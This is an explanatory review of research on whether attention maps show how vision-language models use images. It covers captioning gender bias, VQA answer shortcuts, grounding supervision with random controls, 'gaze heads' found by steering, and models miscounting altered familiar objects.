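Tang and colleagues studied models with attention. They built a test set of 500 images of men and 500 of women, in which most kinds of object appear about equally often with each gender. They report an average error rate for existing captioning models of 12.1% on this set and 7.7% on the ordinary test images, where the usual associations hold.

They report that models with attention described women as men more often than models without it (22.6% versus 15.8%), and suggest that attention makes it easier to learn from context. The comparison covers only three models with attention and two without. It also leaves out two attention models that use an object detector, which made this error only about 9% of the time, so attention alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

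To correct one of the attention models, Tang and colleagues erased the regions it attended to when writing a gender word, then trained it to write "person" for the altered image. If the model had attended to a laptop instead of the person, erasing the laptop would make the rest of the caption harder to write, which would raise the loss. A second version also used outlines of the people in 10% of the training images. For comparison, they trained another model using only the outlines to directly penalise attention outside the person.

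| Training | Women called men | Men called women | Attention on the person | Brightest point on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 61.1% |
| Outlines only | 21.1% | 8.6% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| Erasing only | 16.9% | 4.2% | 25.6% | 64.2% |
| Erasing and outlines | 13.1% | 4.0% | 30.1% | 64.7% |

Using outlines alone mostly moved the errors from women to men, although Tang and colleagues count the result as an improvement. The average of the two error rates was 14.8% before and 14.9% after. Erasing alone put less attention on the person than the outlines did, yet it reduced the average to 10.6%. The amount of attention on the person was therefore a poor guide to how often the model produced the right word.

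### Learning the commonest answer

Question-answering models had a similar shortcut. In the first large dataset of questions about photographs, *VQA* (2015), 22.8% of all answers were "yes", 15.4% were "no" and 3.2% were "2". A model can do fairly well by learning the usual answer to each kind of question, such as "tennis" for questions that begin "What sport".

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced a second version of the dataset, VQA 2.0, which pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. This made the answers more varied, raising their entropy by 56%. But the common answers were still similar in the training and test sets, so models could still improve their test accuracy by learning them.

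Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage by grouping questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then putting each whole group into either the training set or the test set. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same set if the answer to both is "white", while the "What color" questions with the answer "black" may all go into the other set. They also made sure that nearly all the words and answers in the test set appeared in training. In the first version of this benchmark, VQA-CP, the most common sport was tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set.

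A model that answered from the question alone scored 43.0% on the ordinary VQA 2.0 split and 16.0% on the new one. Stacked Attention Networks, which attends to regions of the image, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%. On yes-or-no questions it scored 38.4%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. A score below chance is possible because the split makes the usual training answer wrong. A model could therefore improve its score just by relying less on what it had learned, even if it used the image no better.

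### Training a model to look where people look

One proposed remedy was to show models which regions people use. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave people a question and a blurred image and let them sharpen the parts they needed. The resulting maps did not match the attention of models at the time.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used these maps for training. Their base model, UpDn, receives a set of image regions from an object detector, attends to them according to the question, and passes the result through further layers to choose an answer. Each region $k$ gets a human importance score

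$$s_k=\frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}},$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside the region. With averages of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.

The model's own importance score for the region, $\alpha_k$, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over those features. HINT penalises every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from people:

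$$\mathcal L=\sum_{(j,k)\in S}|\alpha_j-\alpha_k|+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{answer}} .$$

$S$ is the set of such pairs, and the last term is the usual loss for answering correctly, weighted by $\lambda$. Human maps were available for about 6% of the questions.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights instead of the gradients. On VQA-CP, this left accuracy at 39.4%, compared with 39.5% for the base model and 46.7% for HINT. They explain that attention is computed before the final layers, whereas gradients depend on those layers too. Training can therefore move the attention to the right region while the later layers still base the answer on the question instead of that region.

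They supported this by hiding one region at a time and measuring the change in the answer's score. Attention had a rank correlation of 0.10 with that change, compared with 0.48 for gradients, so in this model attention was a much worse indicator of what the answer depended on.

The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence. Nearly all of HINT's lead over attention supervision came from yes-or-no questions, where it scored 67.3% against 43.0%. It did slightly worse on number questions and scored 45.9% against 45.0% on the rest. Yes-or-no questions are also where a model gains most from abandoning the usual training answer.

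### The random-region control

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human maps mattered. They trained HINT with the importance scores reversed, so that it favoured the regions people had ignored. They also trained it with random scores, which either stayed fixed or changed with every pass through the data.

They also tried a method that uses no regions. It adds a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero, so the model fits its training data less closely. The table shows this method applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions. The final column gives accuracy on the ordinary VQA 2.0 split, where the common answers stay the same.

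| Training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test | Yes-or-no questions in the test | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, reversed maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random scores | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random scores | 71.9% | 48.1% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
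| Scores pushed to zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 62.6% |

All versions of HINT gained about eight points on the VQA-CP test, with no statistically significant differences between them. A second method, SCR, gave the same result, scoring 49.1% with relevant regions and 49.1% to 49.2% with irrelevant or random ones. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses make the model forget the common answers. "No" is more common than "yes" in VQA-CP's training questions but less common in its test questions, so forgetting improves accuracy on VQA-CP and lowers it on VQA 2.0.

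Training on human maps did change which image regions the model was sensitive to. The rank correlation between its sensitivity and human attention was 0.10 after training on human maps, 0.05 to 0.06 after training on random scores, and 0.01 in the base model. But even with human maps, only 29.8% of the correct answers were properly grounded, although someone comparing heatmaps before and after HINT could reasonably think that better grounding had raised the accuracy. An answer counted as properly grounded if the most influential region was among the three most relevant to people.

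Human maps may still have some benefit. On VQA 2.0, HINT scored nearly two points higher with them than with random scores, although SCR did no better with them than with random regions. The control doesn't affect the occlusion result, since the correlations of 0.10 and 0.48 don't depend on why accuracy rose. Shrestha and colleagues didn't test attention supervision with random regions, so it is unclear whether supervising attention fails to ground the model or only fails to make it forget common answers.

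Reich and Schultz (2024) offer a different defense of grounding methods in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. The features a detector extracts often lack the information needed to answer the question, and a model can't gain from relying on a region whose features leave out the relevant object. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this in their evaluation, they found that grounding methods could be much more effective.

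### Newer models

None of the models in the captioning and question-answering experiments above was a transformer. The captioning models used LSTMs, apart from a convolutional one in Bhargava's thesis, and UpDn encoded the question with a GRU, another recurrent network. UpDn and the attention model that Tang and colleagues corrected distributed attention only over image regions, so their maps couldn't show a preference for text over the image, and no text token could act as an attention sink. The exact figures may not carry over to current models, but a random control is needed whatever the architecture.

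Two kinds of question-answering experiments examine a related question in recent models. Asadi and colleagues removed the image altogether, while other experiments used counting tests on altered versions of familiar objects.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested gender words in six transformer-based models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. On COCO images of single people, the models' error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points when the prompt contained no examples. In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues' ordinary model mislabeled 34% of women as men and 4% of men as women. The test images differ, so the two results don't measure progress, but the newer models' gap is clearly small on this task.

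The gap in error rates between women and men was much larger when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight example images of women with matching text, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. Examples of one gender shifted errors in captions much less, and had almost no effect on question answering, where the answers seldom depended on gender.

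Xiang and colleagues analyzed error rates, not attention maps, so their results don't show whether a model took the gender word from the person, the surroundings or the examples' text. They found some evidence that the example images matter: when they replaced these with computer-generated pictures and kept their captions, the gender gap shrank in three of four models, counting only captions that mentioned a gender. With four examples of men, for instance, Phi-3.5-vision's gap fell from 2.2 points to 1.9. Masking the person in the test image, as the 2018 study did, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the surroundings.

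## Attention heads that follow what the model is describing

In some vision-language models, a small share of the attention heads attend to whichever part of the image the model is currently describing. Forcing these heads to attend to a different part changes the description to match. This is the best evidence that an attention map can show how the model actually uses the image, provided the map comes from heads like these.

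### Finding the heads with comic strips

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used comic strips because the panels have clear borders and a fixed order. They joined six panels side by side into one image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on. For each question, they recorded how much attention every head gave to each panel from the last token of the prompt.

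Averaged over 500 strips, this gives each head a table with a row for each panel asked about and a column for each panel attended to. A head that follows the question has its largest numbers on the diagonal, and its gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{GazeScore}(l,h)=\frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}A^{(l,h)}_{k,k}.$$

$A^{(l,h)}_{k,k}$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$.

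The score uses raw attention. For example, head A might give 0.30 of its attention to the panel being described, 0.04 to each of the other five, and 0.50 to text, while head B gives 0.002 to that panel, nothing to the others, and 0.998 to text. Their scores are 0.30 and 0.002. Dividing each score by the head's total attention to the image would give A 0.60 and B 1.00, even though B gives almost no attention to the image.

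Raw attention can also rank an indiscriminate head above a selective one. A head that gives 0.15 to every panel, whatever the question, scores 0.15, more than a head that gives 0.10 to the right panel and nothing to the rest. But a head whose attention never changes can't score above 1/6 (about 0.17), because its six diagonal entries are its weights on six different panels, which sum to at most 1. The best heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score above 0.5, so a fixed preference for a panel, a position or a sink can't explain their scores. Most of the model's 1,152 heads score 0.05 or less.

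Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. Most are in layers 20 to 28 of the model's 36. To see what these heads do during ordinary writing, the researchers asked the model to describe all the panels in order and tracked value-weighted attention at every output token. The gaze heads attended to panel 1 while the model described it, shifted to panel 2 within a few tokens of the text moving there, and continued this way through panel 6. When the prompt asked for the reverse order, they moved from panel 6 to panel 1, which rules out a fixed left-to-right scan. A random set of 100 other heads showed no such pattern.

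### Forcing the heads onto a chosen panel

To test whether the gaze heads contribute to the description or only follow it, Gandikota and Bau edited the attention scores in these heads before the softmax. They added a large number $\delta$ to the scores of all image tokens in one panel and subtracted it from those in the other panels. Then they asked the model for the main action or event in the strip.

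Without the edit, the answer usually summarised the whole strip. For one strip, it mentioned a dog's camping adventure. When the gaze heads were forced onto panel 2 of that strip, the answer described a person paddling a boat, and with panel 6 it described a campfire. Over 500 new strips, with each panel as the target once, the answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases. A language model judged which of the six panels each answer fitted best, so guessing would give 16.7%.

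The same edit in 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. In all 1,152 heads it gave 0.9%, because the output became incoherent. This is unsurprising, since softmax weights must sum to 1. The edit doesn't change the scores of text tokens, but a very large $\delta$ takes nearly all the weight away from them too. With every head edited, almost no attention remains for the question or the words already generated.

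Much weaker edits also work, but less often. The success rate was 79.8% with $\delta=10$ and 33.2% with $\delta=1$, which raises the weight of a token in the chosen panel about sevenfold relative to one elsewhere in the strip. The wording of the question also affected the success rate, which ranged from about 65% to 83% over five versions. The 83.1% figure is slightly optimistic because Gandikota and Bau chose the best number of heads using the same strips on which they measured success.

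The 14.6% figure makes the control look more clear-cut than it is. When the random heads came from the half of the model with the lowest gaze scores, the edit succeeded in 38.6% of cases, more than twice the chance rate. Forcing almost any large group of heads to attend to a single panel may therefore have some effect, though forcing the gaze heads has a much larger one.

Gandikota and Bau also redirected the model in the middle of a description by changing the target panel every 50 tokens, in a shuffled order. A judge that didn't know this order matched 71.1% of the text segments to the scheduled panel, compared with 16.4% for random heads. The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3 while their content followed the shuffled order, so the numbering seems to depend on other parts of the network.

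### Natural images and other models

Gaze heads identified with comic strips also influence what a model describes in photographs. Gandikota and Bau forced these heads to attend to the bounding box of one object in a COCO image, then asked the model for the main object in "this part of the image". The model named the right kind of object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when random heads were used. Both figures were higher for large objects, at 80.3% and 36.6%, probably because a model often names a large object anyway. For small objects they were 61.7% and 18.6%, but the test excluded boxes smaller than 750 pixels, which removed about four fifths of the small objects.

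The next table shows the success rate on comic strips in other models, each with the number of heads that worked best.

| Model | Heads edited | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
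| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set of heads. In LLaVA-1.5, such heads may be weaker rather than absent, since 39.0% is well above chance. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that the difference comes from how the vision encoder is trained. By their account, these three models keep it frozen while the language model learns to use images, whereas the others train both. Bunny and Ovis have the same type of encoder, frozen in Bunny and trained in Ovis, but they also have different language models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of freezing the encoder.

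The test may be harder for some models. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only square images, so the researchers squashed each strip until a panel was four image tokens wide. Squashing can't be the whole explanation, because Ovis and InternVL3.5 also received squashed strips. Still, a model that can't tell the third panel from the fourth would fail this search even if some of its heads follow objects in photographs.

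### Localization heads and visual retrieval heads

Kang and colleagues, who also studied visual sinks, used different criteria to select localization heads in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding* (2025). These heads give the image a lot of attention and concentrate it in a small area. The maps of just three of them are enough to draw a box around the object a phrase describes. Concentration alone can't distinguish an object from a sink, so the same group's method for redistributing attention excludes heads that attend mostly to sinks.

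Gandikota and Bau applied their edit to localization heads and to image heads, an earlier set chosen because they attend to the image far more than other heads in the same layer do.

| Heads edited | Gaze heads | Localization heads | Image heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 41.7% | 36.2% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 60.2% | 69.0% | 14.6% |
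| 200 | 73.0% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 13.5% |

The sets differ most among the highest-ranked heads. Of the ten best gaze heads, one is among the ten best localization heads and none is among the ten best image heads. Among the top 100, the gaze heads share 26 with the localization heads and 43 with the image heads, compared with about nine expected by chance in each case. Only 13 heads are in all three top-100 sets.

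This comparison probably puts localization heads at a disadvantage. Gandikota and Bau averaged each head's map over all six questions before measuring how concentrated it was. A head that followed the question perfectly would then seem to spread its attention over the whole strip, so the procedure tends to exclude heads with high gaze scores. Measuring concentration separately for each question might increase both the overlap and the success rate.

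Steering shows that a set of heads is sufficient to change an answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested whether a set is necessary. They used RefCOCO, a task in which a model reads a description of an object and writes the coordinates of a box around it. They scored each head by its attention to the correct area while the model wrote its answer, averaged over 200 examples. Then they switched off the top 20, which they call visual retrieval heads, by setting their outputs to zero.

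Switching off these heads reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 91.3% to 20.4%, while switching off 20 random heads left it at 91.1%. Accuracy also collapsed in the other ten models. Park and colleagues examined the errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the model still wrote properly formatted coordinates, but for the wrong place. Switching off the same heads also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on other tasks, from 88.4% to 74.5% on a counting test and from 66.5% to 43.0% on MathVista. In the four models compared, switching off localization heads lowered RefCOCO accuracy less.

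One of the eleven models is a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama-3. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8% when Park and colleagues switched off 20 heads they had identified in another model built on the same language model. At least one LLaVA model therefore depends on a few heads to locate objects, even though the comic-strip search found little in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

### One step in a longer process

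A head may attend to the correct panel only because other heads have already selected it. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated selecting a panel from reading its letter. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, which letter was inside the star. They ran the model on two such pictures with different questions and copied selected activations from one run into the other. Each kind of information the activations might contain would lead to a different letter, so the model's answer showed which kind had been copied.

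The process has three main steps:

- At the word "star", 16 binding heads in layers 15 to 21 find the panel with that shape. Copying their outputs made the second run answer from the panel chosen in the first run in 85.9% of cases.
- Another 16 heads, called relay heads, carry this location to the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the letter.
- There, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 use the location to read the letter from the image. Copying only their queries moved the answer to the other run's panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads.

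The researchers selected these 32 heads by their effect on the answer, not by where they attend, but 23 of them are among the 100 gaze heads from the comic strips. Of the 18 heads that match the question to the image (the binding heads and two others), only three are among those 100, about as many as expected by chance. A map drawn from gaze heads therefore shows where the model reads, but little about how it selects that location.

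Visual retrieval heads seem to be involved in both steps. If the two studies number layers the same way, their published lists for Qwen3-VL-8B show that six of the 20 retrieval heads are among the 32 gaze heads and six are among the 16 binding heads. Four are in both groups, and 12 are in neither. A random set of 20 heads would share, on average, less than one head with either group.

### What an average over all heads hides

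Only 100 of 1,152 heads follow the description, so averaging attention over all heads is likely to hide them. Suppose each of these 100 heads gave 0.30 of its attention to a panel of 64 image tokens, and every other head gave 0.05 to a single sink token. In the averaged map, the sink would be more than 100 times as bright as the average token in the panel.

An average doesn't always fail in this way. In Park and colleagues' examples, the map averaged over all heads is bright on the correct object. Leaving out the 20 retrieval heads removes most of that brightness, while averaging only those 20 preserves it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the full average works, but they do show that a good map can depend on a few heads. An average that misses the object is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

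Choosing better heads takes only a few labelled pictures. Park and colleagues found nearly the same top 20 heads with five to ten examples as with 200. The pictures used to choose the heads should differ from those used to judge the model, because heads selected for attending to an object will produce maps that are bright on it.

### Heads with more than one job

A name such as "gaze head" describes what a head does in the test used to find it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) warns that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on the full range of data. The paper introduces a tool for browsing what a head attends to in ordinary text and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5.

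Earlier work had found that one head helps measure the length of a line of text. The tool showed that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two halves of a year, such as "1" and "776". Unexpectedly, its attention between the two halves was strong only for years from 1000 to 1986. Another head was known for picking the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find, more generally, earlier content that the model is about to repeat.

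In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues also found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector for "a". Image tokens can mix information in the same way, so a gaze head that attends to a patch may be picking up information other than what is visible there.

These examples come from text, but the gaze heads depend on the task in a similar way. The 32 heads that Gandikota and colleagues found with letters were much less effective when the panels contained small drawings. Copying their outputs from a run with a different drawing changed the named object in only 9.8% of cases, compared with 86.1% for 32 heads chosen on the drawing task. The comic-strip experiments also don't test what gaze heads do when there is no image. If some of them also process text, the steering edit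 disrupts that processing by removing their attention to the text.

Such checks are becoming easier. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### What the heads do when left alone

Steering shows that later layers use what the gaze heads take from the image, but not that the model normally depends on these heads, because the edit forces an extreme attention pattern that the model would rarely produce on its own. Copying queries between runs is a milder intervention, since the queries come from the model processing a real question.

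Blocking the heads tests more directly whether the model depends on them. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the 32 gaze heads from attending to the image at the last token of the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because the tokens between the shape's name and the end of the prompt had already picked up the letter. Blocking this route as well left only 2.6% of the answers correct. The 2B model had less of a backup and kept 25.5% of its answers with only its gaze heads blocked, while the 32B model kept all of them.

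This result is compatible with the collapse that Park and colleagues caused by switching off 20 heads, because Gandikota and colleagues intervened more narrowly. They blocked only attention to the image, at one token, so the rest of the process could continue. Park and colleagues removed the heads' entire output at every token, and their set included binding heads as well as gaze heads.

Unaltered runs also provide evidence. Gandikota and colleagues gave the model rows of ten panels, seven of which contained the target shape, and asked for all the matching letters. The model occasionally skipped one. Before a correct answer, the gaze heads attended most to the correct panel in 95.6% of cases. Before a skip, they did so in only 25.4% of cases, and in 68.3% they attended most to the panel the model named instead. Their attention therefore predicted the model's choice even when the choice was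 wrong.

Letters in panels are a simple case, with one short answer at a time. A harder test would let the model describe photographs freely while hiding each object from only the gaze heads, just before the model would name it. If the descriptions stayed accurate, other heads or earlier tokens would have to be supplying the same information, and a gaze-head map would show only one of the ways image information reaches the text.

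## Right region, wrong answer

A vision-language model can attend to the relevant part of an image and still give a wrong answer. Some of the clearest examples involve altered versions of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs. Models often say the dog has four, even though their attention maps can be bright on the legs.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed one detail of well-known subjects and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to alter car and shoe logos, and wrote code to alter flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. They also drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours.

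They tested five leading models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their average results on the main test. The usual answer is the one that fits the unaltered subject or, for the grids, the surrounding cells.

| Subject | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
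| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |

The average accuracy was 17.1%, or 11.4% without the illusions. The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, and half of those pictures were unaltered, so a model can score 50% on them by always giving the textbook answer.

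People who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 93.8% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, they were correct 50.0% of the time.

Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy to 38.1% and cut the share of usual answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the usual answer. Removing the background also makes the relevant part easier to find, which may explain some of the gain.

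### From the vision encoder to the answer

Vo and colleagues looked for the source of the failure in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has half a billion parameters. They trained linear probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the model's internal vectors. The probes were right 95.3% of the time on vectors from the vision encoder, 91.2% on those from the projector and 89.1% on those from the language model's last layer. The model itself scored 49.7%, about what guessing would score, and answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

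Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides that information with memorised knowledge. But an image generator added the fifth leg in a separate editing step. If the four-legged pictures skipped that step, the probes may have partly detected traces of editing.

If the probes did detect legs, the information was still present at the last layer, but the model failed to turn it into a correct answer. Memorised knowledge explains only part of that failure, because this small model also counts poorly when the objects have no usual number. On pictures of four or five plain rectangles, it scored only 65.5%, compared with 99.4% for a probe on the encoder's output.

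### What the maps of wrong answers show

Vo and colleagues made attention maps for a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the last layer's attention from the answer token to the image. The maps were bright on the relevant parts of altered flags, car logos, grids and three-legged animals, even though the model's answers were wrong. For an Audi logo with five rings instead of four, the map was bright on all five rings, but the model answered "4".

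These are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often this happens. Attention to all five rings also doesn't show that the model counted them, since a model that only recognised the logo might attend to all of them too. The last layer also comes late in the model, so whatever its attention takes from the image passes through only one more feed-forward block before the model chooses a word.

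The map may also come from the wrong step. The researchers describe using the attention weights of the token "3" when the model outputs "3". But a model that writes one token at a time chooses "3" at the previous position, and the query of "3" helps choose the next token. Taken literally, the description means that the map shows what the model attended to just after answering.

In *CounterCount*, a larger comparison, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and altered images and marked the parts to be counted. They found instead that models attend less to those parts when they wrongly give the usual count, and that amplifying this attention can reduce the error.

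The two findings are compatible because rescaling a map hides how much total attention the image receives. If that total halves before a wrong answer, a dog's legs still look as bright in the rescaled map as they do before a correct one.

### Whether newer models still fail

On the original test, GPT-5 scored 30.7% and Grok-4 scored 17.7%. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on chess pieces but only 4.8% on animal legs. On a separate counting test in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 scored 93.2% with original images and 15.1% with altered ones. It gave the usual answer for 84.5% of the altered images.

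Later models do better but are still far from human accuracy. *SABRE* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 60.3% on the benchmark by Vo and colleagues. If that score includes the benchmark's yes-or-no questions, it isn't directly comparable with the 17.1% average, which leaves them out.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with four answer options per question. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, while people's fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models chose the usual count. They chose it much more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra part (22% to 36%).

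The models in this test answered without reasoning step by step. Turning on reasoning in four open models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points, and warning models that some images were altered raised it by 4.3 points. Replacing the animal's name in the question with "animal" changed almost nothing, so the picture alone is enough to trigger the usual count.

Training can help more than instructions. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs in simple drawings. This raised their accuracy on the altered animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but helped little with other subjects.

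Models that learn to point at each item as they count also do better. Moondream-2B, which always points when counting, scored 74.4% on the animals in Vo and colleagues' test. Molmo-72B scored 48.9% overall and 90.1% when it pointed, but it chose when to point and may have done so in easier cases. Telling the five leading models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by only 0.7 points.

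### Highlighting what the model attended to

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary questions, mostly about text in documents and photographs. People had already marked the image region containing the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of several models, tokens inside that region received more attention than other image tokens, even when the model's answer was wrong.

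Comparing attention on the marked region with attention on the average patch is a fairly weak test of whether a model found the right evidence. On a scanned receipt, the marked region contains print, while much of the rest is blank paper. A model that read the wrong line might still give the marked line more attention than the average patch. Comparing the marked line with other printed lines would be a stricter test.

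Liu and colleagues then used the attention to alter the image:

1. Using about 100 examples with marked evidence, they find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches it.
2. For a new question, they average the attention maps from those layers.
3. If a patch is more than ten times as bright as its brightest neighbour, they replace its value with the average of its neighbours.
4. They smooth the map, darken the image where the map is dim, and ask the question again.

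With $e$ as the map's value at a pixel and $I$ as the pixel's original brightness, the new brightness is

$$\hat I=\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\big)\,I .$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A pixel with a map value of 1 keeps its full brightness, one with 0.4 keeps 70%, and one with 0 keeps 50%.

Across eight models and four datasets, the share of answers exactly matching the correct one rose by an average of 5.7 points, and a score that gives credit for partly matching words rose by 6.8. Simply instructing the models to attend to the visual evidence raised exact matches by about 0.1 points, and an earlier method that masks the image using only the last layer's attention raised them by 2.2.

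The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but the highlighted region came from Qwen2.5-VL's attention, which Liu and colleagues used for both LLaVA-NeXT models and both InternVL models for technical reasons. The four models that used maps from their own family gained an average of 5.5 points, so the method doesn't depend on maps from another family. But only those four models' results can show that a model benefits from evidence it had already attended to.

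Most errors also remained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, so its wrong answers fell by less than a fifth. In the remaining errors, the model may have attended to the wrong place, or it may have misread the right one even with the surroundings darkened. Highlighting random regions of the same size would show how much of the gain came from choosing the right region.

### Two kinds of failure

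Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) name these two possibilities in *SPD-Faith Bench*. They showed 12 models pairs of photographs that differed in the colour, position or presence of an object, and asked about the differences. In "perceptual blindness", the attention map is dim on the changed area and the model guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the map is bright there but the model describes the change incorrectly. The five-ring Audi logo would be an example of the second.

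The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because directing attention to the right place can directly fix only the first kind. Lv and colleagues illustrate both kinds with example maps but don't count how often each occurs.

They also measured how often models contradicted themselves, for example by answering "yes" both when asked whether two images were the same and when asked whether they were different. GPT-4o did so in 5.0% of easy cases and 22.8% of hard ones, which the researchers attribute to guessing under uncertainty. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less on hard pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B falling from 23.0% to 12.2%. A model that can't detect a small change may consistently call the images identical, so consistent answers don't show that it saw the difference.

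### Does a sharp map predict a correct answer?

People often take a map concentrated on one spot as a sign that an answer is reliable. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged each layer's attention over heads and answer tokens, rescaled it to sum to 1 over the image, and computed its entropy,

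$$H=-\sum_s m_s\ln m_s ,$$

where $m_s$ is the share of patch $s$. A map with all its attention on one patch has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over 576 patches has an entropy of 6.36. They also counted the separate bright areas besides the main one.

Across 3,090 items, the correlation between the number of extra areas and correctness was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036. The correlation between entropy and correctness was −0.012. The items were 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended questions.

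Neither measure depends on whether the bright area is the right one, so a map focused on a blank wall scores as sharp as one focused on the object. The result therefore shows that sharpness is a poor guide to correctness, but it doesn't show that location is also a poor guide.

Mann and colleagues also trained classifiers on 11 features of the maps, such as entropy and the number of bright areas. The classifiers predicted whether an answer was correct with 52% to 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The next table compares the AUCs of sharpness and other predictors on POPE (50% is chance).

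| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the map | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 54.1% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 78.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Probe on internal vectors, best layer | 95.6% | 73.8% | 97.1% |

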